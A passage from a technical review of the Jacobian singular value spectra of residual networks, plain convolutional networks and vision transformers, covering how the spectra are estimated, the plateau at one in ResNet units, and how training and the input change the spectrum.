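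Rothauge and colleagues moved the cutoff to 1.01, which takes it off the plateau, but the polynomial must still rise from zero to one between 1 and 1.0201, the square of 1.01. If the largest singular value were 5, the eigenvalues of JᵀJ would run from 0 to 25, and the polynomial would need a degree in the high hundreds, by a rough calculation. Each degree requires one product with J and one with Jᵀ. For a first-stage unit, this is still far less work than a full decomposition.

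Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole distribution of singular values, which is known as the spectral density. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector w, for example with entries of +1 and −1.
2. Run k steps of the Lanczos method on JᵀJ from w. The result is a k × k matrix T that is zero except on its diagonal and the two diagonals next to it.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of T. Their square roots are estimated positions in the spectrum. The weight of each is the squared first entry of its eigenvector, multiplied by the squared length of w.
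4. Repeat with other random vectors and average.

The weights add up to the number of inputs, so the total weight above 1.01 estimates how many values lie above 1.01. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) points out that one run can be used to estimate any number of functions of the spectrum, so the mean squared gain and the entropy take almost no extra computation. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) notes that separate machines can process the random vectors in parallel, since the vectors are independent.

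Epperly and colleagues prove a bound on the error, which they measure by rescaling the eigenvalues to lie between −1 and 1 and taking the average distance the estimated ones would have to move to match the true ones. An expected error of ε takes at most 38/ε Lanczos steps per vector and 14/(ε²n) vectors for a matrix of side n, or one vector if that number is below one. For n = 16,384 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 380 steps with one vector. They say one vector is usually enough for one or two digits of accuracy by this measure, but warn against relying on one for other purposes.

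A density estimate is poorly suited to counting the singular values above one. Moving 10,000 singular values from 0.999 to 1.001 barely changes the distribution but raises the count by 10,000. The estimate can therefore show that there is a plateau at one and roughly how wide it is, but not which side of one its values are on. For CIFAR-10 networks, it is safer to compute the full decomposition.

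### Choices that change the answer

Two people who both report "the singular values of a residual unit" may have measured different matrices.

- **Batch normalisation.** In training mode, this layer computes its means and variances from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images, and the Jacobian has extra terms. At test time it uses stored constants. The classifier's stability concerns test time, but PyTorch, the library that Rothauge and colleagues used, creates networks in training mode, and the user has to switch.
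- **The ReLU at zero.** Software has to pick a derivative at the kink, and PyTorch picks zero. Rothauge and colleagues report that the discontinuity does not appear to matter much in practice.
- **The skip connection.** Rothauge and colleagues include it, whereas Li and Papyan leave it out and study DB. If the final ReLUs are all on and B is 0.1 times the identity, every singular value of the branch is 0.1 and every one of the unit is 1.1. If B is −0.1 times the identity, the branch has the same spectrum, but the unit's values are all 0.9. The branch's spectrum does give a limit: no singular value of the unit can exceed one plus the largest singular value of DB.
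- **The weights or the Jacobian.** *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes power iteration as the standard tool for weight matrices. As with the bound of Szegedy and colleagues, the result is the same for every image. With a convolution, power iteration has to apply the filter to a whole activation map. Treating the filter's entries as a small matrix gives a different number. A 3 × 3 filter with every entry equal to 1/9 has length 1/3 as a list of nine numbers, but it leaves a constant image unchanged except at the borders, so its largest gain is close to one.

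Automatic differentiation can also miss part of the network, because programmers often block gradients at certain points to save memory. Products with the Jacobian then omit any dependence that passes through those points. The experiments in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* required a version of the model without these blocks. A check in single precision confirmed that it produced exactly the same states as the original.

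### The Jacobian test

A wrong Jacobian still has singular values, and they may look plausible. In an appendix, Rothauge and colleagues recommend a test. Pick a direction d and a small number ε, and compute two lengths:

raw difference = ‖F(x + εd) − F(x)‖

linearised error = ‖F(x + εd) − F(x) − εJd‖

Then make ε ten times smaller and repeat. If J is right, each step divides the raw difference by about 10 and the linearised error by about 100, so the error shrinks ten times faster. If J is wrong, the error generally shrinks no faster than the raw difference. With F(x) = x² at x = 1, the correct derivative is 2, and the test easily exposes a value of 1.9:

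| ε | Raw difference | Error with J = 2 | Error with J = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0201 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 0.001 | 0.002001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |

ReLU networks do not follow this pattern neatly. The linearised error can jump whenever a ReLU switches, and once ε is too small to switch any, the error is zero apart from rounding. Rothauge and colleagues suggest using a smooth activation function for the test. Double precision also helps, because the linearised error falls a hundredfold at each step and in single precision the rounding error soon exceeds it.

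The test checks Jv but not Jᵀu, which most of the methods above also need. A second test draws random u and v and checks that the dot product of u with Jv equals the dot product of Jᵀu with v.

### Many images

All these figures are for one image, and each new image needs its own Jacobian. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, wanted the largest singular value of the input-output Jacobian over all of ImageNet. With 1,000 classes and images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, each Jacobian is a 1,000 × 150,528 matrix, which takes up 0.6 GB. Each checkpoint, a saved state of the network during training, requires about 1.2 million of these matrices. They estimate that one checkpoint takes nearly as much computation as training the network, which for a ResNet-50 takes about 106,000 gradient evaluations on batches of 1,024 images.

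For ResNet-50 they therefore used 200,000 random images at each of 11 checkpoints. The largest value in a subset can't exceed the largest in the full set, but they found that the choice of subset made little difference. They also wrote their own power iteration, which in some cases ran almost ten times as fast as PyTorch's standard matrix norm routine.

Much of the computation goes into building the Jacobians. Building one row by row takes a backward pass per class, so 1.2 million images with 1,000 classes require 1.2 billion passes, about 11 times the 108 million in 90 epochs of training. Ten rounds of matrix-free power iteration per image would take 24 million matrix-vector products, each requiring roughly as much computation as a pass through the network.

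## What do the layer spectra of a trained residual network look like?

In 2019, Rothauge and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly every unit of a ResNet-56 and a ResNet-110. Most of a unit's singular values were one, a minority were above one, and the rest were smaller or zero. They took both networks from a public collection of trained models and ran many test images through them, but published results for only a few images, which they describe as arbitrary and representative.

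### The measured spectra

The published plots show the singular values from largest to smallest for the fifth unit of each stage in both networks, with the curves for five test images overlaid. Each curve starts above one, flattens at one, and then drops. The five curves nearly coincide, and the plots for the two networks look much alike. According to Rothauge and colleagues, these units are typical of all units except the first in each stage.

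Since some values lie above one, every unit in the plots has unstable directions. To see how the spectrum changes with depth, they sorted the singular values of each ResNet-110 unit into groups, for a single image:

| Singular values | Through stages 1 and 2 | Through stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.01 | Number falls slightly | Number falls slightly |
| Between 0.99 and 1.01 | Number rises | Number falls sharply |
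| Zero | Number falls slightly | Number rises sharply |

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The rank of the unit Jacobians starts high, rises slightly over the first two stages and falls substantially in the third.

Rothauge and colleagues interpret the slight fall in the number of singular values above one as a sign that, by their measure, the units become more stable with depth. This interpretation is doubtful in the third stage, because the units there also map many more directions to zero, which can lower the number by itself. Adversarial perturbations also grow most abruptly at the end of that stage.

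*Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* proves that the rank of a network cannot increase with depth, but this theorem does not explain the loss of rank in the third stage. It applies to the Jacobian from the input to a given layer, which is a product of matrices, and a product never has a higher rank than any of its factors. The Jacobian of a single unit has no such constraint, and its rank rose in the first two stages, so something specific to the third stage must explain the fall.

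### Why so many singular values equal one

The singular values of a residual unit's Jacobian have a plateau at one if the unit's branch affects few directions. The Jacobian is J = D(I + B), where D zeroes the outputs that the final ReLU turns off and B is the branch Jacobian. If m outputs are on and B has rank r, at least m − 2r singular values of J are exactly one.

The squared singular values of J are the eigenvalues of J Jᵀ, so the proof works with that matrix:

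1. Multiply out, using the fact that D² = D:

   J Jᵀ = D( I + B )( I + Bᵀ )D = D + D( B + Bᵀ + B Bᵀ )D

2. The n − m outputs that are off have only zeros in their rows and columns. They account for n − m singular values of zero.
3. Among the m active outputs, D is the identity. There, J Jᵀ equals the identity plus a matrix E, which consists of the active rows and columns of B + Bᵀ + B Bᵀ.
4. This sum equals B(I + Bᵀ) + Bᵀ. Both terms have rank at most r, so the sum has rank at most 2r, and so does E.
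5. E therefore maps at least m − 2r perpendicular directions to zero. J Jᵀ leaves these directions unchanged, so each has eigenvalue one, and the singular value is the square root of one.

If a hypothetical unit has 4,096 outputs, the size of a third-stage map, with 2,000 of them on and a branch of rank 500, then at least 2,096 of its singular values are zero and at least 1,000 are exactly one. The proof does not determine the other 1,000.

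An inequality due to Weyl says more about those. Riedi, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Singular Value Perturbation and Deep Network Optimization*, use it to study what a skip connection does to a layer's singular values. One consequence is that adding a matrix of rank r shifts the sorted list of singular values by at most r places. Without the branch, the Jacobian of the invented unit is D, whose list is 2,000 ones followed by zeros. With the branch, the list must look like this:

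| Position in the sorted list | Singular value |
|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | One or more |
| 501 to 1,500 | Exactly one |
| 1,501 to 2,000 | Between zero and one |
| 2,001 to 4,096 | Zero |

The number of unstable directions can't exceed the rank of the branch's Jacobian. This conflicts with an assumption in *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), which argues that depth makes residual networks easier to train if the singular values of the identity plus the branch's Jacobian are greater than one. It calls this a mild condition that standard residual blocks with ReLUs satisfy. But all n singular values can exceed one only if the branch's Jacobian has full rank, and in the measured units most of them are at one.

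The factor of two in m − 2r comes from the fact that the branch reads from some directions and writes to others. Suppose all the outputs are on, and the branch maps a single input direction v to an output direction u with a gain of one, and maps every direction perpendicular to v to zero. The branch has the same spectrum whatever u is, but the unit does not:

| Direction of u | Singular values of the unit that differ from one |
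|---|---|
| Same as v | 2 |
| Perpendicular to v | 1.62 and 0.62 |
| Opposite to v | 0 |

When u and v are perpendicular, a rank-one branch moves two singular values off the plateau, one up and one down. When they point in opposite directions, the branch cancels the skip connection and the unit has no unstable direction.

All of this is a derivation, and the data from Rothauge and colleagues can't confirm that low rank produced the plateaus they saw, because they don't report the number of outputs that were on in each unit (m) or the rank of its branch (r). If r is more than half of m, the bound guarantees nothing. But r can't exceed the number of active outputs in the ReLU between the branch's two convolutions, so a plateau is certain in any unit where that ReLU has fewer than half as many active outputs as the final one. Counting both would take one forward pass per image.

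### Weak branches

A plateau does not require a low-rank branch. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that scaling down the weights of a branch brings all the singular values of a residual block between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, for some small ε. This applies to blocks without a final ReLU. In a block with one, m singular values lie in that range, where m is the number of active outputs, and the rest are zero. Riedi and colleagues prove that ε need be no larger than the largest singular value of the branch. If that value is at most 0.01, the m singular values lie between 0.99 and 1.01, even if the branch has full rank.

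*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) multiplies the largest singular values of the branch's two convolutions to bound that of the whole branch. This assumes that batch normalisation never amplifies a change. But its scales are learned, and some may well exceed one in a trained network. If they do, the product must include them too.

Weyl's inequality also covers the mixture of the two cases, which is probably closest to a real network. Let k be the number of singular values of DB that exceed 0.01, where DB is the branch Jacobian after the final ReLU. Then:

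- at least m − 2k of the unit's singular values lie between 0.99 and 1.01
- at most k of them lie above 1.01

Rothauge and colleagues used these cutoffs, so their count of unstable directions is a lower limit on the number of directions in which the branch has a gain above 0.01. This count can be much lower than that number, because a branch that opposes the skip connection adds nothing to the count.

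The formula also gives a possible reason why the plateau narrows in the third stage. The rank of the unit is at most m, so the growing number of zeros is consistent with the final ReLU turning off more outputs. In the invented unit, if m fell from 2,000 to 1,200 and the rank of the branch stayed at 500, the guaranteed plateau would shrink from 1,000 values to 200, an 80 per cent loss from a 40 per cent cut in active outputs. A higher-rank branch would also narrow the guaranteed plateau, by two values for each extra dimension of rank, compared with one for each output turned off. The published spectra do not separate the two effects.

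### Units that resize the activation map

The first units of the second and third stages have no significant share of singular values near one. The first unit of the first stage, which keeps the size of its feature map, has a plateau there, but it is less pronounced than in later units.

The derivation explains the missing plateaus. A unit that changes the size of its map can't add its input directly to the correction, so its skip connection resizes the input first. If C is the Jacobian of the resizing step, the unit's Jacobian is D(C + B), and C Cᵀ replaces the identity in J Jᵀ. A plateau at one then requires C Cᵀ to act as the identity in many directions.

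Whether it does depends on how the skip connection resizes. There are two common designs:

- **Copying and padding.** The skip connection keeps every second row and column of each grid and fills the new channels with zeros. In the second stage it copies 4,096 of the 16,384 inputs into 8,192 outputs, so C has 4,096 singular values of one and the rest are zero. A weak branch would leave a plateau at one, though a shorter one than in other units.
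- **A learned projection.** The skip connection is a 1 × 1 convolution that moves two positions at a time. It applies the same 32 × 16 matrix of weights at each of 256 positions, so its singular values are the 16 singular values of that matrix, each repeated 256 times. A weak branch would leave up to 16 short steps at whatever heights training produced. Batch normalisation after the projection changes the heights but not the number of steps.

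The measured spectra fit the learned projection better, although Rothauge and colleagues do not say which design their networks used.

*On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation* (2022) put the identity back into such a unit and compared small networks on MNIST. One network had a learned 1 × 1 skip connection, and another added to it a fixed averaging step, rescaled so that all its singular values were one. In histograms averaged over the first ten training iterations, the singular values of the block Jacobians shifted upwards with each fixed skip connection, and the networks with more of these connections trained faster. Because the Jacobians come from the very start of training, they show the effect of the architecture before the weights have changed much.

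### Scaling the skip connection

Rothauge and colleagues tested the role of the skip connection by multiplying it by a factor α in one arbitrarily chosen unit:

output = ReLU( αx + R(x) )

The plateau moved to α, but the rest of the spectrum did not scale with it. The proof above predicts this. With J = D(αI + B), the identity term in J Jᵀ becomes α²I and the remainder still has rank at most 2r, so at least m − 2r singular values are exactly α.

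Riedi and colleagues show that as α increases, a nonzero singular value changes at a rate equal to the cosine of the angle between its left and right singular vectors, provided no other singular value equals it. They derive this for a layer without a final ReLU, but the same formula holds with one. If the branch does not respond to an input change in a given direction, the output change points the same way as the input change, so the cosine is one and the singular value rises exactly as fast as α. In other directions the unit rotates the change, and the singular value rises more slowly or even falls.

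For the rank-one branch with perpendicular u and v, doubling the skip connection moves the plateau from 1 to 2. The other two singular values go from 1.62 and 0.62 to 2.56 and 1.56, whereas doubling them would have given 3.24 and 1.24.

The height of the plateau therefore comes from the architecture and does not have to be learned. This makes the count of unstable directions sensitive to small changes in α. With α = 1.02, the whole plateau would lie above the 1.01 cutoff, and the count for a first-stage unit could rise by thousands, although each of those directions would grow by an extra 2 per cent.

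A general skip connection sets the height of a plateau in a layer's singular values, and it can also limit the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Riedi and colleagues show that if the largest singular value s of the branch is below one, adding the identity keeps this ratio at or below (1 + s)/(1 − s), which is 3 when s is 0.5. Without a skip connection, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. They study the ratio because gradient descent behaves better when it is small. If the layer ends in a ReLU, its smallest singular value can fall below 1 − s, because the ReLU removes rows from the Jacobian, which can lower singular values but never raise them.

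### Mixing the weights with noise

It is tempting to credit the plateau to good training, since Glorot and Bengio had proposed in 2010 that deep networks learn better when the mean singular value of each layer's Jacobian stays close to one. Rothauge and colleagues thought the structure of the unit was the likelier cause. Their second experiment shows that the weights matter too. They replaced the trained weights θ of one unit with a mixture

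θ(t) = tθ + (1 − t)η

where η is Gaussian noise scaled to the same norm as θ, and t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the trained weights). With pure noise there was no plateau, and the singular values were more spread out. As t increased, a plateau formed and became widest at t = 0.5. Beyond that it lost some of its width, and the values spread out again.

The cleanest comparison is between the two ends of the experiment, trained weights and random noise, because the weights have the same norm at both. The unit has a skip connection at both ends, so the skip connection alone does not produce a plateau. The trained weights must be arranged so that the branch has little effect in many directions, whereas noise of the same norm affects nearly all of them.

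The peak in the middle is harder to interpret, and it may have little to do with what the network learned. Independent noise is almost perpendicular to the trained weights, so the norm of the mixture is √(t² + (1 − t)²) times the original. This factor falls from 1 at either end to a minimum of 0.71 at t = 0.5. A branch has two convolutions in a row, so if the stored batch normalisation constants stayed the same, its gain at the midpoint would be roughly half that of a branch with full-norm weights, which would leave more singular values near one. Rescaling each mixture to the original norm would have separated the effect of the weights' size from that of their arrangement, but Rothauge and colleagues do not report such a control.

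Theory about untrained networks also suggests that the size of the weights matters. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* derives its result for random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of skip connections, and simulations with ten layers of width 500 already matched it. With such small weights, a residual network has singular values near one before training. The noise in the 2019 experiment was as large as the trained weights, so it did not meet this condition.

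### Later measurements

Li and Papyan, who cite the 2019 paper, come closest to replicating it. They measured branch Jacobians in networks with 16 residual blocks. In fully connected versions, these Jacobians had rank at most equal to the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the ten largest singular values were clearly larger than the next ten.

If that rank is exact, the bound gives a very wide plateau. With the 512 numbers per layer in those networks, half of the outputs on and a branch of rank ten, at least 236 of the 256 active singular values would be one. However, this network classified only 58.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The convolutional networks reached 88.5 per cent, but Li and Papyan do not claim the same limit on rank for them. They also computed only the leading singular values, and they used training images. They trained with a large weight decay (a penalty on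 the size of the weights), set to 0.1 for the convolutional models, which they say strengthens the effects they report. There still seems to be no full spectrum of a trained ResNet that confirms the 2019 plateau.

Their other results help explain the values above one. In the fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the top singular value of the i-th branch was close to 1/i from about the fifth block onwards, so the largest singular value of the sixteenth unit could be at most about 1.06. They also found that the top left and right singular vectors of a branch line up. This is the case in which u equals v, where the branch adds to the skip connection and pushes a singular value above one without pulling another below it. The alignment was absent before training and in networks trained without skip connections, so it requires both training and skip connections.

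A different kind of network shows a tendency in the opposite direction. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, reassembled a trained 48-block residual network from its shuffled layers, with tabular data in place of images. In each block, the product of the two weight matrices had a negative trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), between −13.5 and −7.4. Park explains this by assuming that the blocks preserve length on average. For a block without a final ReLU, the mean squared singular value is

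1 + ( 2 × trace of B + sum of the squared entries of B ) / n

The squared entries of the branch Jacobian can only raise a block's mean squared singular value, so a mean of one requires the branch Jacobian to have a negative trace on average. Park did not measure whether the blocks preserve length. But he found negative traces again in a second network he trained from scratch on the same data, so they are probably not an accident of one training run. Negative traces can coexist with the alignment that Li and Papyan found, since a few strong directions may reinforce the skip connection while many weak ones oppose it.

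Training may also leave most of a spectrum largely unchanged. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) trained a ten-layer network of width 64 with random switches instead of ReLUs, and only the top singular values changed much from their starting points. This is less surprising given the task, which was to learn a linear map of rank ten, with no real images.

Comparing a real network's spectra before and after training would separate the effects of its architecture from those of learning. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) makes this comparison for language models and reports that training reshapes the Jacobians of individual layers. For ResNet-110, the same comparison would show how much of the plateau exists before training and whether the sharp narrowing in the third stage is learned.

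## How do architecture, training and the image change the spectrum?

The plateau of singular values at one depends on the skip connection, so a network without skip connections should have a different spectrum. A plain layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and applies a ReLU. Its Jacobian is DW, where D is the diagonal matrix of the ReLU's derivatives. If the weights are small, the singular values of DW are near zero instead of one.

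### Plain convolutional networks

Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, computed the spectra of two small plain networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks had no batch normalisation, and they shrank the activation maps with strided convolutions, which skip positions, instead of pooling. For each layer, the researchers linearised the whole map from the image to that layer, computed all its singular values and took the median over 50 test images.

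In the wider network, the spectra of the first five layers had similar shapes. The largest singular value grew from layer to layer while the small ones fell sharply. The sixth layer had far fewer singular values, because its convolution shrinks the map and its ReLU removes rows of the Jacobian.

These Jacobians cover all layers up to a given one, so their spectra are not comparable with those of single residual units. Multiplying matrices spreads the spectrum even when each factor's singular values are moderate. For example, if six layers each scale one direction by 1.2 and another by 0.8, and these directions line up across layers, the product has singular values of 2.99 and 0.26.

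How far a ReLU lowers a layer's singular values depends on which outputs it switches off. Suppose three outputs have the weight rows (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (0, 1), which give singular values of 1.41 and 1.01. If the ReLU switches off the third output, the two remaining rows point in almost the same direction, and the singular values become 1.41 and 0.14. Behrmann and colleagues prove that a small singular value appears whenever the removed row is nearly perpendicular to all the remaining rows, unless those rows map its direction exactly to zero.

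They looked for this effect in layers 2 and 5 of the wider network by comparing the singular values just before and just after the ReLU. The values fell only slightly. They think this is because the layers have so many outputs that when the ReLU removes a row, other rows still cover its direction.

The narrower network behaved differently at layer 5, where it had fewer outputs and the number of nonzero singular values dropped. Losing the smallest ones improved the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero value, but the layer also mapped more input directions to zero. This ratio can therefore improve because a layer discards information.

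### Image transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. ViT-B-16, a standard version, uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels and has 12 blocks. Each block contains two residual branches. Self-attention combines information from different tokens, and a small fully connected network processes each token separately.

Self-attention multiplies the tokens by learned matrices, then replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. The softmax function turns dot products between tokens into these weights, which are positive and add up to one. The weights therefore depend on the tokens they multiply.

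This makes its gain harder to limit than that of a ReLU network. A ReLU network has a finite number of on-off patterns and one Jacobian for each, so there is a largest gain over all possible inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no such limit. In the simplest case, each token is a single number, and the i-th output is

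f_i = P_i1 x₁ + P_i2 x₂ + … + P_iN x_N,   with P_ij proportional to exp( a x_i x_j )

where a is a constant that comes from the learned weights. If x_i is zero, all the attention weights for that output equal 1/N, and the derivative of f_i with respect to x_i is

a × ( variance of x₁, …, x_N ) + 1/N

Moving x_i slightly away from zero shifts the attention weights towards the tokens on one side. The further apart the tokens are, the more this shift moves their weighted average. With a = 1 and tokens at 0, t and −t, the derivative at the middle token is 2t²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. The derivative grows without limit as t increases, and so does the largest singular value, because it is at least as large as any entry of the Jacobian.

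The proof requires tokens of unbounded size. If the tokens are bounded, the Lipschitz constant is finite, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* notes that the known bounds on this constant grow with the size of the input and the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues add that knowing the constant is finite is of little use if it may be very large.

Layer normalisation keeps the tokens bounded. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Tokens in ViT-B have 768 entries, so each has a length of about 28 before the learned scale. Many transformers place this step at the start of each residual branch, so attention receives only normalised tokens.

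However, layer normalisation has a Jacobian of its own. For a token with standard deviation s, a short calculation gives two kinds of direction:

- Adding the same amount to every entry, or stretching all the deviations from the mean by the same factor, leaves the normalised token unchanged. These two directions have a singular value of zero.
- In every other direction, the singular value is 1/s before the learned scale. A token with a standard deviation of 0.1 has its changes amplified tenfold.

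The gain of layer normalisation would grow without limit as a token's spread approached zero, but implementations add a small constant ε to the variance, which caps the gain at 1/√ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the cap is 1,000. Kim and colleagues also prove that layer normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant, but a finite constant can still allow a lot of growth.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* uses the bounded length of normalised tokens to derive a limit on the largest singular value of ViT-B-16. The limit, which is calculated rather than measured, is a product of 12 factors, one per block. Each factor is one plus a term for attention and a term for the fully connected network. The attention term includes the matrices that transform the tokens before and after averaging, but leaves out the matrices that determine the attention weights. In the derivation above, those matrices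 determine a, and the derivative grows with a, so making them large enough would push the largest singular value above the limit even with normalised tokens.

Measuring a block's full spectrum is difficult because of its size. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, ViT-B works on 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, 151,296 numbers in total, so the Jacobian of one block would fill 92 GB in single precision. Recent work on image transformers and other vision models has measured related quantities instead:

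- *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) uses the Jacobian from the tokens at a chosen layer to the output of a task, such as estimating depth. By default it keeps the 20 strongest directions.
- *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses the Jacobian from the image to a vision model's final representation, and estimates how many independent directions the model responds to. Among the four models whose spectra it plots, Barlow Twins had a flat spectrum, which means similar sensitivity in many directions.
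- Saratchandran and Lucey (2026), in *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance*, tracked the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value for attention in ViT-B during training. But they differentiated with respect to the weights, so their Jacobian describes how a training step changes the output, not how a change in the image does.

None of these is the spectrum of a block with respect to its own input, and no one seems to have published that spectrum for an image transformer. A low-rank branch guarantees a plateau at one, by the derivation for residual units, but layer normalisation lowers the maximum possible rank by only two per token, which is far too little to guarantee a plateau. If image transformers have a plateau, it probably comes from weak branches.

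*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* computed the Jacobian of every layer in three language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, each Jacobian is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, because each token's vector has 4,096 entries. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value was about a million in the first five layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the next fifteen, and between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve. The same measurement should be easy on an image transformer such as ViT-B, where the corresponding matrix would be only 768 × 768.

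### Before and after training

Much of the theory of Jacobian spectra concerns networks before training. Its best-known goal is dynamical isometry, in which all the singular values are close to one. The idea comes from work by Saxe and colleagues on deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices without activation functions. According to *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, the number of epochs these networks needed to learn did not depend on depth if their initial weights were orthogonal matrices, but increased with depth if they had independent Gaussian weights.

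The difference arises when the layers' matrices are multiplied together. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal and preserves all lengths, so every singular value is exactly one at any depth. Gaussian matrices can be scaled to preserve the mean squared singular value, but the singular values of their products spread out with depth. For wide square matrices scaled this way, random matrix theory gives a largest singular value of 2 for one layer, 5.3 for ten layers and 16.5 for a hundred, while most of the others fall towards zero.

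According to the 2019 review *Optimization for deep learning*, Saxe and colleagues did not see the benefit of orthogonal weights in nonlinear networks. Pennington and colleagues later calculated the full spectrum for infinitely wide nonlinear networks and found that sigmoid networks can achieve isometry with orthogonal weights but not with Gaussian ones.

These results describe random weights, and there is no reason to expect training to preserve isometry. A classifier has to give different answers to some images that are close together and the same answer to many that are far apart. If two images from different classes are 0.1 apart and their target outputs differ by 2, the network needs an average gain of at least 20 along the straight line between them to reach both targets. Within a class, the ideal gain is close to zero. An isometric network is a good starting point for training, but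 a trained classifier should have a different spectrum.

Storm and colleagues observed how training changes the largest singular value. They trained tanh networks with eight hidden layers of 50 units to classify points in a plane into two classes. The initial weights had one of three sizes, and the smallest gave mostly negative Lyapunov exponents, which means that small changes shrank on average. After training, the exponents centred around zero for all three sizes, so the average growth per layer was neutral, although individual inputs had exponents well above or below zero.

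The best measurements of how the largest singular value grows during training come from Khromov and Singh, who trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional version of the handwritten digits. They recorded the largest singular value of the input-output Jacobian at every training example and kept the maximum. By the end of training, this maximum had grown 63-fold in a network with hidden layers of width 256 and 40-fold in one of width 65,536, averaged over four runs.

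The second figure matters because many theories of very wide networks assume that training barely changes their initial function. Even at a width of 65,536, the initial Jacobian was a poor predictor of the final one. ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet showed the same upward trend.

Some of this growth may come from the scale of the scores. The networks were trained with cross-entropy, a loss that can keep falling as the scores of correctly classified examples grow. Such scaling also widens the margin, the gap between the two highest scores, so it doesn't make the classifier easier to fool. But Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with the mean squared error, which has fixed targets and so doesn't keep falling as scores grow, so scale alone can't explain the trend. Dividing each singular value by the margin of the same example would show how much of the growth affects predictions.

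Growth also depends on how hard it is for the network to fit its training data. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The largest singular value rose with width until the networks were just big enough to fit the training set, then fell as they became wider. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the training labels shuffled. As the share of shuffled labels increased, the largest singular value again rose and then fell. They suggest that a network has to vary more sharply to memorise wrong labels, and that it learns a smoother function once there are too many to memorise.

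It is less clear how long the growth continues. In the fully connected networks it seemed to level off late in training. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models an upper bound, calculated from the weights, on the Lipschitz constant and derives that the bound grows without limit near convergence. This bound can keep growing while the singular values at the training examples do not.

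Training can also concentrate a spectrum in fewer directions. The clearest evidence again comes from a language model, OLMo 3 7B, because *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* compared versions from before and after training. It multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and estimated how many directions carry the product, using the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values. This number fell from about 326 to about 42, out of 4,096. The architecture was the same, so the drop comes from training.

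### From one image to another

Rothauge and colleagues found that the spectrum of a given unit in their ResNets was nearly the same for all five test images, but Storm and colleagues found large differences between inputs. On the two-class problem in the plane, where Storm and colleagues' networks reached at least 98 per cent accuracy, the largest exponents formed ridges along the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. In deep networks, the direction of greatest stretching ran across the boundary.

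The ridges, like the gain of 20 above, arise because a network must change its output by a fixed amount over the short distance between neighbouring points of different classes. On the ridge, the total growth from input to last hidden layer levelled off as depth increased, since the distance between the points determines how much growth the task needs. The second-largest singular value kept shrinking exponentially, so the sensitivity of deeper networks was increasingly concentrated in one direction.

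They then trained a fully connected network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each on MNIST, and it classified 98.88 per cent of the digits correctly. To map the images in two dimensions, they added a layer with two units just before the output and retrained only the end of the network. The ten digits formed ten clusters, with small or negative exponents in the middle of each cluster and larger ones around it. With 16 layers, a difference of 0.1 in the exponent corresponds to a factor of about five in the largest singular value.

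Three results connect the exponent with the classifier's mistakes:

- The error rate on test images was higher where the exponent was larger.
- So was the uncertainty of the prediction, measured by the entropy of the average prediction of ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights.
- Along an adversarial path that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent began small, rose as the path approached the decision boundary and then fell again.

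These correlations come from one small network and do not show that the exponent is a better warning sign than the predicted probabilities, which take far less computation.

The ridges also fade as networks become wider. Storm and colleagues explain this with the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which the largest singular value no longer depends on the input. A wide network maps inputs to a space with many dimensions, where training the output layer alone can separate the classes, even if the hidden weights are random. In their experiment with random hidden weights, the error fell as the width grew, although training all the weights still gave a lower error.

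### Does the exponent always peak at the boundary?

Later theory shows that the ridge depends on the loss and on where the measurement stops. In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) analyse two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. If r is the signed distance from the boundary and α is the distance between the class means divided by the variance, the ideal probability p of the second class is the sigmoid of αr. Its derivative, αp(1 − p), is largest at the boundary, where p is one half.

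The ideal score depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, it is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is simply αr, so its gain is α everywhere. With squared error and targets of −1 and 1, the ideal score is 2p − 1, and the gain peaks at the boundary. For α = 2, the largest singular values are:

| Output and loss | At the boundary | At distance 2 from it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.035 |
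| Score, squared error | 1.00 | 0.071 |
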